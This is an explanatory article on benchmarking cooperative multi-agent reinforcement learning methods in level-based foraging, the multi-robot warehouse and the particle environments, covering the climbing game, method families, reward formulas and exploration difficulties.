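# Testing multi-agent coordination with level-based foraging, the robotic warehouse and the particle environments

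## What a coordination test measures, and the methods being tested

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in one shared environment. An agent is a program that receives some information, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. When every agent receives the same reward, the problem is cooperative, and the agents have to learn to act together. Researchers test learning methods for such teams in small simulated worlds, including three common ones. In level-based foraging (LBF), agents on a grid combine their levels to collect food. In the multi-robot warehouse (RWARE), robots on a grid fetch requested shelves. The multi-agent particle environments (MPE) are a family of continuous two-dimensional worlds with movement and simple messages.

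Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) released LBF and RWARE as open-source software in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. They tested nine standard methods on LBF, RWARE, MPE and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II that was already a prominent test in the field.

### Agents, observations and one shared reward

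At each time step in these worlds, every agent receives an observation, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, the world moves to a new state, and the team receives one reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. An agent's policy is a rule that takes the agent's history (everything it has observed and done so far) and gives either an action or a probability for each action.

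The formal name for this set-up is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by listing its parts: the agents, the states, each agent's possible actions and observations, the probabilities that govern the next state and what each agent sees of it, the reward function $R$, the number of steps $H$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The team looks for policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ that maximise

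$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t})\right], \qquad a_{i,t} \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_{i,t}).$$

All agents share a single $R$, so none has a private goal. Each action $a_{i,t}$ depends only on that agent's own history $h_{i,t}$, so the agents cannot confer before they act.

### The climbing game

Coordination can fail even with no grid, no hidden information and no future to plan for. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed this with the climbing game, in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time and both receive the number in the matching cell of a payoff table.

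| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

(Some papers print the rows in another order. The game is the same.)

The best joint action, A with A, pays 11. If one agent plays B instead, both lose 30. An agent that does not yet know what its partner will do has to average over the possibilities. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculated these averages against a partner that picks at random: −6.33 for A, −5.67 for B and 1.67 for C. So A looks like the worst choice and C the best, although C can never earn the first agent more than 5. If the partner splits its other plays evenly between B and C, it must already be playing A more than about 61% of the time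 for A to become the first agent's best choice. The partner is in much the same position, so A is not the best choice for either agent until the other already plays it most of the time.

Learners improve on that outcome but don't reach the best one. Claus and Boutilier followed pairs of agents that kept a running estimate of each action's payoff and increasingly chose the action with the highest estimate. The pairs began with both agents choosing C, for a payoff of 5. One agent then found that B against C gives 6 and switched, and its partner followed, raising the payoff to 7. They stayed there because B with B is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. Claus and Boutilier also tried agents that could see each other's actions and kept a separate estimate for every joint action. The extra information made little difference in the plain form of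 the method, since these agents still chose by averaging over what they expected the partner to do.

This trap is called relative overgeneralisation or shadowed equilibrium, among other names. Modern methods fall into it too. Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine methods on 25-round episodes of the game, where earning 11 every round totals 275 and earning 7 every round totals 175. Four of the methods ended at exactly 175 in every run. Two others averaged 185 and 195, so some of their runs found the 11.

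One solution is optimism, where an agent ignores bad outcomes on the assumption that its partner was merely experimenting. Matignon and colleagues found that ordinary Q-learning with carefully tuned exploration reached the best joint action in 16% of 500 trials, while a variant that raises its estimates but never lowers them reached it in all of them. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies a similar idea to a more modern learner and reports the full 275. Optimism works less well when rewards are noisy. When Matignon and colleagues made the reward for both agents choosing B random, but still averaging 7, the optimistic variant succeeded in only 7% of trials because lucky draws inflated its estimate of that action's value.

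So the game is solvable, and it is useful as a quick check for one specific weakness. *QSIM* (2026) still uses it for this, as does *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which runs it alongside LBF.

### Four difficulties

To any one agent, the others are part of the environment, so the environment changes as they learn. The usual guarantees for single-agent learning assume an environment with fixed rules, so they don't hold here. Learning from stored experience makes the problem worse, because the memory holds episodes with partners that have since changed their behavior. Amato recounts that some early researchers switched off the memory after finding that their agents did better without it.

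Credit assignment is the problem of working out whose actions led to the reward. If one robot delivers a shelf while another spins in place, both receive the same reward, so the spinning looks a little more useful than it was. In a fully cooperative task, the reward often depends only weakly on any single agent's actions, and each agent has to distinguish its own small effect from the effects of everyone else's choices.

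Joint exploration is another difficulty. Agents discover good actions by trying random ones, but some good actions are rewarded only if several agents try them together. If two agents in the climbing game have settled on both playing B, and each picks a random action 10% of the time, both will play A about once in 900 rounds. In about 56 of those rounds, one will play A while the other plays B, with a penalty of 30 each time, so evidence against A accumulates much faster than evidence for it. Larger teams also add noise. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that at least one is exploring is $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. With ten agents and an exploration rate of 5%, at least one agent is acting at random in about 40% of steps.

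Partial observability means that each agent sees only part of the state, for instance the cells next to it. A sensible policy then has to depend on past observations, and the number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. By Amato's formula, an agent with only two actions, two possible observations and five steps has $2^{31}$ deterministic policies, about two billion, and a pair of such agents has $2^{62}$ combinations. Nobody searches that space directly. In practice the agents' networks often keep a compressed memory of the past, and a team can also fail because that memory leaves out information it needs.

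### Three families of methods

Papoudakis and colleagues sort their nine methods into independent learning, centralised policy gradients and value decomposition. The last two families use centralised training with decentralised execution, which means the agents may use joint information while they learn, but afterwards each acts on its own observations.

Independent learning applies a single-agent method to each agent and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent estimates the Q-value of each action, which is the return it expects after taking that action given its own history, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. IQL is off-policy, meaning that it learns from stored past experience as well as from current behaviour. Independent advantage actor-critic (IA2C) gives each agent two networks, an actor that chooses actions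 and a critic that estimates the expected return. Actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more likely. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) has the same two networks but limits how much the policy can change in one update, which lets it use each batch of experience several times. Both IA2C and IPPO are on-policy, meaning that they learn only from the agents' current behaviour.

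Centralised policy gradient methods train one actor per agent, using a critic that receives joint information from all the agents. The critic is used only during training.

- MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a critic on everybody's observations and actions, off-policy. Its design suits continuous actions, so in grid worlds it needs a mathematical workaround to handle discrete ones.
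- COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) goes after credit assignment. It compares the value of what the team did with the average value if one agent had acted differently and the others had done the same.
- MAA2C (multi-agent advantage actor-critic) is IA2C with a critic that sees the state of the whole environment.
- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) is IPPO with the same change.

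A critic with information about both players does not by itself solve the climbing game. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a centralised critic based on joint histories gives each actor the same update, on average, as an independent critic would. The centralised critic has a separate value of 11 for both agents playing A. But each actor controls only its own action, so its update weights that 11 by how often the partner currently plays A, and the agent still averages over its partner's actions. The individual updates are also noisier than with an independent critic. The proof assumes that the critics are already accurate, and in real training a joint value may be easier to learn, so centralised critics can still help in practice. Lyu and colleagues also warn that a critic given only the state, without the agents'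 histories, can push the policies in the wrong direction when agents have to gather information before they act. They recommend giving the critic both.

Value decomposition learns one value for the team and builds it from a value per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the agents' values. QMIX combines them with a small mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. In both methods, if every agent picks its own best action, the result is also the best joint action according to the team estimate, which avoids a search through all the combinations. In the climbing game, whether action A is better than B for one agent depends on the other agent's simultaneous action, and neither VDN nor QMIX can represent that dependence. Amato notes this limit for QMIX in general.

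Of the nine methods, Amato says MAPPO and IPPO do very well on the standard benchmarks, VDN is now used mostly as a baseline, and MADDPG and COMA are no longer widely used, although their ideas still are.

Any of these methods can run with or without parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network weights. With sharing, each agent usually feeds its own identity number into the network so that the agents can still behave differently. Sharing lets one network learn from the whole team's experience, but when agents have very different jobs, that network has to learn them all. Sharing also makes the distinction between the families of methods somewhat less clear. Amato points out that the usual implementations of IPPO (independent PPO) share parameters and are therefore a form of centralised training, despite the name.

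### Why researchers wanted tests beside StarCraft

In SMAC, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. It is a demanding test and slow to simulate. Papoudakis and colleagues timed 10,000 random steps of each task on a single thread of a laptop processor. LBF took between 0.12 and 0.26 milliseconds a step, and SMAC between 0.78 and 2.49. MPE (0.09 to 0.49) and RWARE (0.45 to 0.80) fell mostly in between. The absolute times depend on the machine, but the relative difference greatly affects how long experiments take. On-policy methods in their benchmark trained for 40 million steps in SMAC and 20 million in LBF. At the laptop's speeds, simulation alone would take about 28 hours for one run of the slowest SMAC battle, and a little over one hour for an LBF task with three agents. A careful comparison needs several runs of every method on every task, so a slow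 simulator limits how many questions a small laboratory can investigate.

Papoudakis and colleagues also built LBF and RWARE to test exploration, which they thought was underrepresented in multi-agent benchmarks, though many single-agent ones are dedicated to it. Both environments use sparse rewards, which are zero on almost every step. Agents in SMAC and MPE receive rewards often, so they can learn something even from clumsy behaviour.

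It is also hard to change one factor at a time in SMAC. The scenario "3s_vs_5z" pits three agents against five enemies, while "Corridor" pits six against 24, with different units and a map whose terrain the agents have to exploit. If a method wins the first and loses the second, the cause could be the number of units, their types or the terrain. In LBF, a researcher can change the grid size, the number of players or the number of food items and keep the other two fixed. The task 15x15-3p-5f, for example, has a 15x15 grid, three players and five food items.

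Finally, SMAC may be less partially observable than it appears. Each unit sees only within a limited radius, but Amato describes the domain as nearly fully observable and gives this as a reason that critics using only the state work well there. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that many popular benchmarks lack real partial observability. Success in SMAC therefore does not necessarily show that a method can cope with missing information.

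Papoudakis and colleagues characterise the three alternatives as follows. The agent counts are those of their benchmark tasks.

| Environment | Observability | Reward | Learning agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBF | Full or partial | Sparse, but less so than in RWARE | 2–4 | Coordination |
| RWARE | Partial | Very sparse | 2–4 | Finding any reward at all |
| MPE | Full in most tasks, partial in one | Dense | 2–3 | Partners that change while one learns |

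## Level-based foraging: joint action under sparse reward

In LBF, agents walk around a grid and pick up food. Each agent and food item has a level, and a group of agents can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. A level-1 agent can pick up a level-1 item alone but needs help with a level-3 item. The agents in a group must act in the same time step, which makes LBF a test of joint action.

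### From unfamiliar partners to a shared benchmark

In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) fully describe a game they first presented in 2013. They studied ad hoc coordination, in which an agent joins partners it knows nothing about and has made no agreements with. In their hardest test, one agent played with two such partners on a 10x10 grid with eight food items. Some partners followed simple scripts, others learned during play, and a few switched behaviour mid-game. An agent that planned ahead while updating its beliefs about its partners cleared the grid in 83% of 1,000 games. Three existing learning methods cleared it in 73% to 75%. Six people each played all 1,000 games in the agent's place over seven days and cleared the grid every time.

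Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, made partners harder to predict by requiring the planning agent to estimate each one's level and field of view from its movements. On a 10x10 grid with one partner, the planner finished 98% of games with the correct values and 71% with random guesses. When it failed with random guesses, it had often got stuck repeating the same useless actions. On a 15x15 grid with two partners, it finished 79% with the correct values and 41% with random guesses.

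The version that most researchers now use appeared in 2020, and *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) was the first paper to publish results with it. In its experiments, every agent learns from scratch alongside the others, which tests whether a whole team can discover cooperation together. The original 2013 game tested whether a newcomer could fit in with partners who already had their own ways of playing.

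The reward changed along the way too.

| | 2013 game | 2017 game | 2020 open-source version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Whole numbers | Between 0 and 1 | Whole numbers |
| Reward for an item | The item's full level, to every agent that loaded it | 1, to the team | A share for each agent that loaded it, in proportion to its level |
| Reward on other steps | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

### The rules

An episode begins with agents and food at random positions and with random levels. Each time step then goes as follows.

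1. Every agent receives its observation, a list of triplets of the form (x, y, level). The food items come first and the agents after them, so a task with three items and two agents gives each agent 15 numbers.
2. Every agent chooses one of six actions: stay, move north, south, west or east, or load. If an agent tries something impossible, such as walking into an occupied cell, the software replaces the action with staying put.
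3. Loading succeeds if the agents loading an item stand next to it and their levels add up to at least its level. The item then disappears and those agents receive a reward.
4. The episode ends when all the food is gone or the time runs out. Christianos and colleagues allowed 25 steps, and the current software allows 50 by default.

Failed attempts don't accumulate. If one agent loads now and its partner loads a step later, both attempts fail.

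The observation gives each partner's position and level but not whether the partner is trying to load, so an agent has to guess this from where the partner is standing. When an agent has limited sight, the triplet for anything it cannot see becomes (−1, −1, 0), which is also the triplet for food already eaten. An agent without memory therefore can't tell whether an item is out of view or gone.

### The reward, and why agents may compete

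When a group $L$ of agents loads an item of level $F$, agent $i$ in the group receives

$$r_i = \frac{F \cdot \ell_i}{\left(\sum_k F_k\right)\left(\sum_{j \in L} \ell_j\right)},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the agent's level and the first sum in the denominator covers all the food in the episode. Each item is worth its share of the total food level, and the agents that loaded it divide that value in proportion to their own levels. If the team collects everything, the rewards of all the agents add up to exactly 1.

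Suppose two agents have levels 1 and 2, and two items have levels 3 and 1, so the total food level is 4. Loading the large item together gives the level-1 agent a reward of (3 × 1)/(4 × 3) = 0.25 and the level-2 agent (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. The small item gives a total reward of 0.25, and either agent could load it alone.

| What happens | Level-1 agent | Level-2 agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both load the large item | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
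| The level-1 agent loads the small item alone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The level-2 agent loads the small item alone | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both load the small item | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Neither agent can lift the large item alone, so both have a reason to cooperate. But if the level-2 agent helps with the small item, the level-1 agent's reward falls from 0.25 to 0.08 and the team gains nothing, so each agent would rather reach that item first. In the 2013 game, every helper received a reward equal to the item's full level, so sharing an item did not reduce anyone's reward.

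The formula also gives agents a reason to prefer lower-level partners. When collecting a level-3 item, a level-2 agent receives two-thirds of the value with a level-1 partner but only two-fifths with a level-3 partner. POSGGym's *Level Based Foraging*, the documentation for another implementation of the game, describes the individual-reward setting as a social dilemma.

Most research on cooperative methods removes this competition by giving every agent the same reward. Christianos and colleagues did this for QMIX, which needs a common reward, by giving every agent the sum of the individual rewards. In the example, both agents would receive 0.75 for the large item and 0.25 for the small one, whoever collected it. The agents no longer have a reason to race, but the credit assignment problem returns. Results with individual rewards and results with a common reward therefore come from different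 problems, although the grid looks the same.

### Settings that change the problem

The most important option is cooperative-only food, marked "c" or "coop" in a task's name. It sets every item's level to the sum of all the agents' levels, so everyone has to load at once. The software's documentation advises using it with at most four agents, and an item has only four neighbouring cells. Cooperative-only food removes the competition even when rewards are individual, because the agents always divide an item in the same proportions. It also removes every reward that an agent could earn alone, which isolates the problem of discovering a joint action. Papoudakis and colleagues could not get any of their nine methods to learn this variant with three or more agents. (POSGGym has an option with the same name, "force_coop", but its documentation describes it as sharing the rewards.)

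Sight radius controls partial observability. By default each agent sees the whole grid. The code "2s" limits its view to two cells in each direction, a 5x5 square that covers at most a quarter of a 10x10 grid, so agents have to search for food and for each other. In the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, on a 10x10 grid with three agents and three items, this change alone lowered IPPO's best average return from 0.98 to 0.70, but IA2C's only from 1.00 to 0.94.

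The number of food items affects how often agents are rewarded and how they should divide the work. With a single item, agents earn either the full reward or nothing. With more items, agents have more chances to find a reward by accident, but each one is worth less, and the agents must decide who goes where and in what order. Scores can be lower with more food. For example, with four agents on a 15x15 grid, IPPO's best average return was 0.98 with three items and 0.67 with five.

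Some versions can also penalise failed loading. The standard reward makes a failed attempt free, apart from the lost time, so an agent beside a heavy item can keep trying until help arrives. A penalty makes LBF more like the climbing game. In the example above, suppose that both agents are beside the large item and that a failed attempt costs the agent that made it an amount $c$. If its partner loads one time in six, the level-2 agent expects

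$$\tfrac{1}{6}(0.5) - \tfrac{5}{6}c$$

from loading. This is negative whenever $c$ is more than 0.1, so the agent learns to avoid the one action that the team needs. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that standard methods do settle for safe behaviour in longer games that penalise failed coordination.

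Penalty sizes are hard to compare between versions. *Level-Based Foraging*, the documentation and code for the AI company InstaDeep's implementation, sets the penalty to zero by default. If a researcher turns it on, the code subtracts it from every agent's reward, including agents nowhere near the food. By default, the code also divides the penalty by the total food level and by the combined level of the agents that tried to collect the food. In the example, a penalty setting of 1 would lower each agent's reward by 0.125 when the level-2 agent fails alone and by 0.25 when the level-1 agent does. POSGGym has dropped the penalty option.

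### Walking to the nearest food

A policy of walking to the nearest food and repeatedly trying to load it does quite well in LBF. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used this policy, called H1, as one of their scripted partners. It ignores the food's level and what the other agents are doing. A more careful script, H3, walks to the nearest food that it can load alone.

H1 works because many items need only one agent, and because agents that are close together often have the same nearest item, so they end up loading it together without having planned to. With a single item on a fully visible grid and enough time, H1 solves even the cooperative-only task, since every agent walks to that item and keeps loading.

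It fails when the agents have different nearest items. If two level-1 agents start at opposite ends of a grid, each beside a level-2 item, both will load until time runs out and the team's return will be 0. If either agent walked across to help the other, they could collect both items and score 1.0. H3 avoids this deadlock by ignoring items that one agent can't load alone. In the earlier example, two H3 agents would collect the small item, never go after the large one, and finish with a return of 0.25.

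Learning agents tend to develop similar behaviour. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's planning agent often misidentified its learning partners as H1 or H3, because the partners had learned much the same behaviour and did not coordinate effectively. Papoudakis and colleagues describe going straight to food as a local optimum that is hard to improve on. Crossing the grid to help a partner takes several unrewarded steps. An agent that mostly follows its current policy and occasionally tries a random action will rarely complete the walk, so it rarely learns that helping leads to a reward.

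The nearest-food policy, H1, is therefore a useful baseline. If a trained team scores no higher than H1, its score is poor evidence that it has learned to coordinate. POSGGym includes H1, H3 and three other scripts. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, used similar scripts as teammates for a learning agent.

Even beating H1 may not require agents to pay much attention to their partners. If all the agents can see the whole grid, a fixed rule such as "always go to the leftmost item" brings them to the same place. Such a rule would be enough for many cooperative-only tasks, and agents that train together can settle on one without learning to respond to each other.

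### Finding a joint action by chance

Agents have to load an item together at least once before they can learn that doing so earns a reward, and at the start of training they act more or less at random. If two agents are beside an item that needs both of them, and each chooses to load with probability 1/6, they load together with probability 1/36, or about 2.8%, in any one step.

They may not get many attempts, because random agents wander off. An agent beside the food stays where it is if it chooses to stay, to load, or to walk into the food, which is three actions out of six (assuming that the other cells around it are free). Both agents stay with probability 1/4. The chance $q$ that they load together before either leaves satisfies

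$$q = \frac{1}{36} + \left(\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{36}\right)q,$$

which gives $q = 1/28$, or about 3.6%. The same calculation for larger groups gives much smaller numbers.

| Agents needed | Chance of loading together in one step | Chance of doing so before anyone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 28 |
| 3 | 1 in 216 | 1 in 190 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,296 | 1 in 1,216 |

The agents also have to arrive at the same time. An 8x8 grid with two food items has 62 free cells, and four of them surround any given item. Two agents at random positions are both beside that item about 0.3% of the time. Counting both items, two random agents would load together about once in 5,700 steps. If the task needed three agents, they would load together about once in a million steps. Joint loading is even rarer on larger grids.

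These estimates are rough, but they fit the published results. Papoudakis and colleagues trained off-policy methods for two million steps in LBF and on-policy methods for 20 million. Random behaviour would produce about 350 joint loads with two agents and about two with three agents over two million steps, rising to about 3,500 and 20 over 20 million. In the benchmark, six of the nine methods reached a return of 1.00 on the cooperative-only 8x8 task with two agents and two items, but none learned the cooperative-only variant with three or more agents.

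Tasks that mix food levels are easier to learn. An agent acting at random beside an item it can lift alone succeeds one step in six, so it can learn to approach food and load it without help. Two agents that have both learned this will load a heavy item together as soon as they stand beside it at the same time.

Christianos and colleagues found that when one agent learned faster than the rest, it increasingly went for food it could collect alone, because its partners were still wandering aimlessly. Their method lets each agent learn from the others' experience as well as its own, so the agents improve at similar rates. On a 15x15 grid with three agents and four items, agents trained this way reached a final return of 0.43, compared with 0.13 for independent learners.

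Another way around the problem is to change the reward. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) uses a task in which three agents, each seeing only the adjacent cells, must load a single item together. The team receives 0.33 each time an agent first reaches the food and another 1 when all three load it, so agents can learn to find the food before they have ever loaded it. This makes the experiment easier to run but removes much of the exploration problem that LBF was meant to pose. A perfect score is also about 2 instead of 1, so the returns are not comparable with those from the standard game.

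### What a return of 1.0 means

With the standard reward, a team return of 1.0 means that the agents collected all the food before the time limit. Christianos and colleagues describe the return as the fraction of items collected, but their formula weights each item by its level, so lower returns are harder to interpret. In the two-item example, a team that collects one item scores either 0.25 or 0.75, depending on which one it collects. With four items of equal level, 0.75 would mean that the team collected three.

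The return also doesn't measure how long the team took. The 2013 game penalized agents 0.01 for each step without a successful load, but the current version has no such penalty. The discount factor still gives agents some incentive to finish quickly during training. At a typical value of 0.99, a reward after 40 steps is worth about three-quarters of the same reward after ten. The published returns are undiscounted, so a team that clears the grid in 12 steps and one that needs 49 both score 1.0.

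A perfect return also does not prove that the agents cooperated. Unless all the food requires cooperation to collect, one strong agent may collect most of it while the others do very little. *Coordination Matters* (2026) therefore reports failed loads and synchronisation failures alongside the return.

Critics often object that small LBF tasks are now too easy to separate good methods from average ones, and they are largely right. With full sight, seven of the nine methods tested by Papoudakis and colleagues scored at least 0.96 on the cooperative-only 8x8 task, and two methods that both score 1.00 can differ only in speed. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, the makers' introduction, reports that the easiest variants take only a few minutes to solve. Small tasks are still useful for catching bugs before a longer experiment, since a method that fails on them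 probably has something wrong with it.

On a larger task, a 15x15 grid with three agents and five items, the same benchmark gave IA2C a return of 0.89 and QMIX only 0.09. Partly for this reason, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) moved to harder LBF tasks with more agents in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*. They argue that a large grid tests two skills in sequence, because agents must first search for the food together and then load it simultaneously. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) uses tasks with limited sight and food that agents can only load together, and still names the sparse reward as a significant challenge.

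## The robotic warehouse: long action sequences and congestion

In RWARE, a robot can complete any delivery without help, but it has to carry out a long sequence of actions before it receives any reward, and it shares narrow aisles with other robots doing the same job. The difficulty in LBF is instead getting several agents to act in the same step.

### The warehouses behind the simulation

RWARE is a simplified version of the robotic warehouses that Kiva Systems first installed permanently in 2006. In these warehouses, robots bring the shelves to the workers, who would walk to the shelves in a conventional warehouse. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes small robots that drive under a shelving unit about three feet square, lift it and carry it to a station at the edge of the floor. There, a worker called a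 picker takes out the items that customers have ordered. The robot then stores the shelf in an empty place.

The pickers never have to leave their stations, and Wurman and colleagues report that the pickers' productivity typically at least doubles. In their example of a bookseller shipping 100,000 boxes a day, about 200 robots serve 25 stations.

Wurman and colleagues call the robots "essentially independent" because none relies on another to finish its task. But the robots share the floor, and MIT News' *AI system keeps warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* reports that in warehouses with hundreds of robots, a small jam can grow into a massive slowdown. Researchers at MIT and the technology firm Symbotic built a system for these warehouses that learns which robots should go first.

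RWARE keeps the basic cycle of fetching a shelf, delivering it and putting it back.

### The map, the actions and the view

The software comes with four maps. Shelves stand in blocks two columns wide and eight rows long, separated by aisles one cell wide. Robots deliver shelves to two goal cells in the middle of the bottom row. The software leaves out the block nearest the goals so that robots have room to queue.

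| Map | Grid (columns × rows) | Positions for blocks (rows × columns) | Shelves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 10 × 11 | 1 × 3 | 32 |
| Small | 10 × 20 | 2 × 3 | 80 |
| Medium | 16 × 20 | 2 × 5 | 144 |
| Large | 16 × 29 | 3 × 5 | 224 |

(Papoudakis and colleagues give the width of the tiny and small maps as 11, but three blocks and four aisles add up to 10.)

A task's name gives the map and the number of robots, so tiny-4ag is the tiny map with four robots. Researchers can draw their own layouts as a few lines of text in their code, with one letter for shelves and another for goals. A bigger map takes almost no extra time to simulate. With four robots, Papoudakis and colleagues measured the same time per step on the tiny and small maps.

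At each step a robot can turn left, turn right, move forward one cell, load or unload a shelf, or do nothing. The software's documentation, *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, lists only the first four, but its code examples show five actions. InstaDeep's *RobotWarehouse Environment*, which documents another implementation, calls the fifth "noop". Robots cannot move backward, so a robot needs two steps to turn around before it can go back the way it came.

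A robot can drive underneath the shelves when it isn't carrying one, but a loaded robot can't pass a standing shelf, so it normally has to keep to the aisles. It can put its shelf down only in an empty storage slot.

Each robot sees a 3x3 square centred on itself. Its observation consists of 71 numbers:

- three for its own column, its own row and whether it is carrying a shelf;
- four for the direction it faces;
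- one for whether it is standing in an aisle;
- seven for each of the nine cells in view, giving whether a robot is there, which way that robot faces, whether a shelf is there and whether that shelf is on the request list.

A robot knows its own position but has to be next to or under a shelf to find out whether anyone has requested that shelf. Researchers can widen the view from one cell in each direction to two, which increases the observation to 183 numbers.

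The request queue always contains $R$ shelves. When a robot brings a requested shelf to a goal, it receives a reward of 1, and another shelf, chosen at random, replaces that one in the queue. An episode lasts 500 steps. The team's return is the number of deliveries, so it has no fixed maximum, unlike in LBF, where the maximum is 1.0.

When two robots try to enter the same cell, the software gives priority to a robot that is itself blocking others. Suppose that A and B both try to enter an empty cell, and C is waiting to move into A's current cell. Letting A go first means that two robots can move instead of one. If nobody is waiting behind either robot, the choice is arbitrary. The losing robot stays where it is and pays no penalty. (In InstaDeep's version, a collision ends the episode.)

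### One delivery, step by step

If we number the columns of the tiny map 1 to 10 from the left and the rows 1 to 11 from the top, the left-hand block of shelves occupies columns 2 and 3. A robot is in column 4, row 2, facing down the aisle. The shelf in column 3, row 5 is on the request list, but it comes into the robot's view only when the robot reaches row 4.

| Stage | Actions | Steps so far | Reward |
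|---|---|---|---|
| Drive down the aisle to row 5 | Forward 3 times | 3 | 0 |
| Drive under the shelf | Turn right, forward | 5 | 0 |
| Pick it up | Load | 6 | 0 |
| Return to the aisle | Turn twice, forward | 9 | 0 |
| Drive to the bottom row | Turn right, forward 6 times | 16 | 0 |
| Enter the goal in column 5 | Turn left, forward | 18 | 1 |
| Leave the goal | Turn twice, forward | 21 | 0 |
| Drive back up to row 5 | Turn right, forward 6 times | 28 | 0 |
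| Enter the empty slot | Turn left, forward | 30 | 0 |
| Put the shelf down | Unload | 31 | 0 |

The whole cycle takes 31 steps, and only the eighteenth earns a reward. The trip is fairly short and involves no searching or traffic. In the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, MAPPO did best on tiny-4ag, averaging 49.42 deliveries per episode, or one delivery per robot every 40 steps.

The last 13 steps earn no reward directly, but a robot that skips them can't pick up another shelf. Its next reward depends on finding a free slot, and free slots are scarce because every slot starts with a shelf in it. If only one robot is carrying a shelf, the only free slot is the one that shelf came from. By the time the robot reaches the goal, that slot is six rows away and outside its view, so the robot has to either remember where the slot is or search the aisles for it.

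A robot that learns to deliver but not to put shelves back will therefore make about one delivery per episode. If a team of four is stuck at a return of about 4, this may be the reason. The documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *marlware*, a page in a software directory, describes a script for controlling the robots by keyboard, one at a time, which is a quick way to learn the sequence and see which moves the rules block.

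### Why random exploration rarely completes a delivery

A robot that picks each of the five actions with equal probability has a $1/5^{18}$ chance, or about one in 3.8 trillion, of producing the first 18 steps above in exactly that order. Its chance of succeeding is much higher, because it could also take other routes and waste any number of steps. Looking at where a random robot loses its progress gives a more useful picture of the difficulty.

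The first obstacle is the slot itself. The same action loads and unloads, so a robot that has just lifted a shelf may put it straight back down. After driving in from the aisle, it also faces the wrong way and must turn around before it can leave. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that it gets the shelf out before putting it down, when it currently faces the aisle, faces sideways or faces away. Standing shelves block the other three directions, so

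$$p_0 = \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}p_0 + \tfrac{2}{5}p_1, \qquad p_1 = \tfrac{2}{5}p_1 + \tfrac{1}{5}p_0 + \tfrac{1}{5}p_2, \qquad p_2 = \tfrac{2}{5}p_2 + \tfrac{2}{5}p_1.$$

The solution is $p_2 = 1/11$. The tiny map has 32 shelves and two requests, so the lifted shelf is a requested one only one time in 16. About one lift in 176 therefore brings a requested shelf out into the aisle.

After that the robot has to reach a goal, and random driving makes slow progress. On open floor, a robot that turns as often as this one typically ends up about $\sqrt{0.4n}$ cells from where it started after $n$ steps. It needs about 90 steps to get six cells away, whereas driving straight would take six. It helps that unloading has no effect in an aisle, so the robot can't drop the shelf there by accident.

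Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine methods on tiny-2ag and found that five learned nothing useful. Even at their best point in training, these five averaged only 0.12 to 0.48 deliveries per episode, or one reward every 1,000 to 4,200 steps.

A single lucky delivery also teaches the robot little about the early actions that led to it. Christianos and colleagues trained their actor-critic agents with five-step returns, so the update for each action uses the next five rewards and the critic's estimate of the rewards after that. In the example, the reward at step 18 directly affects only the updates for steps 14 to 18. It affects the update for step 13 once the critic has learned that the situation at step 18 is valuable, and it reaches earlier steps in the same way. The robot needs several updates, and usually several deliveries, to learn that turning towards the shelf at step 4 was a good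 idea.

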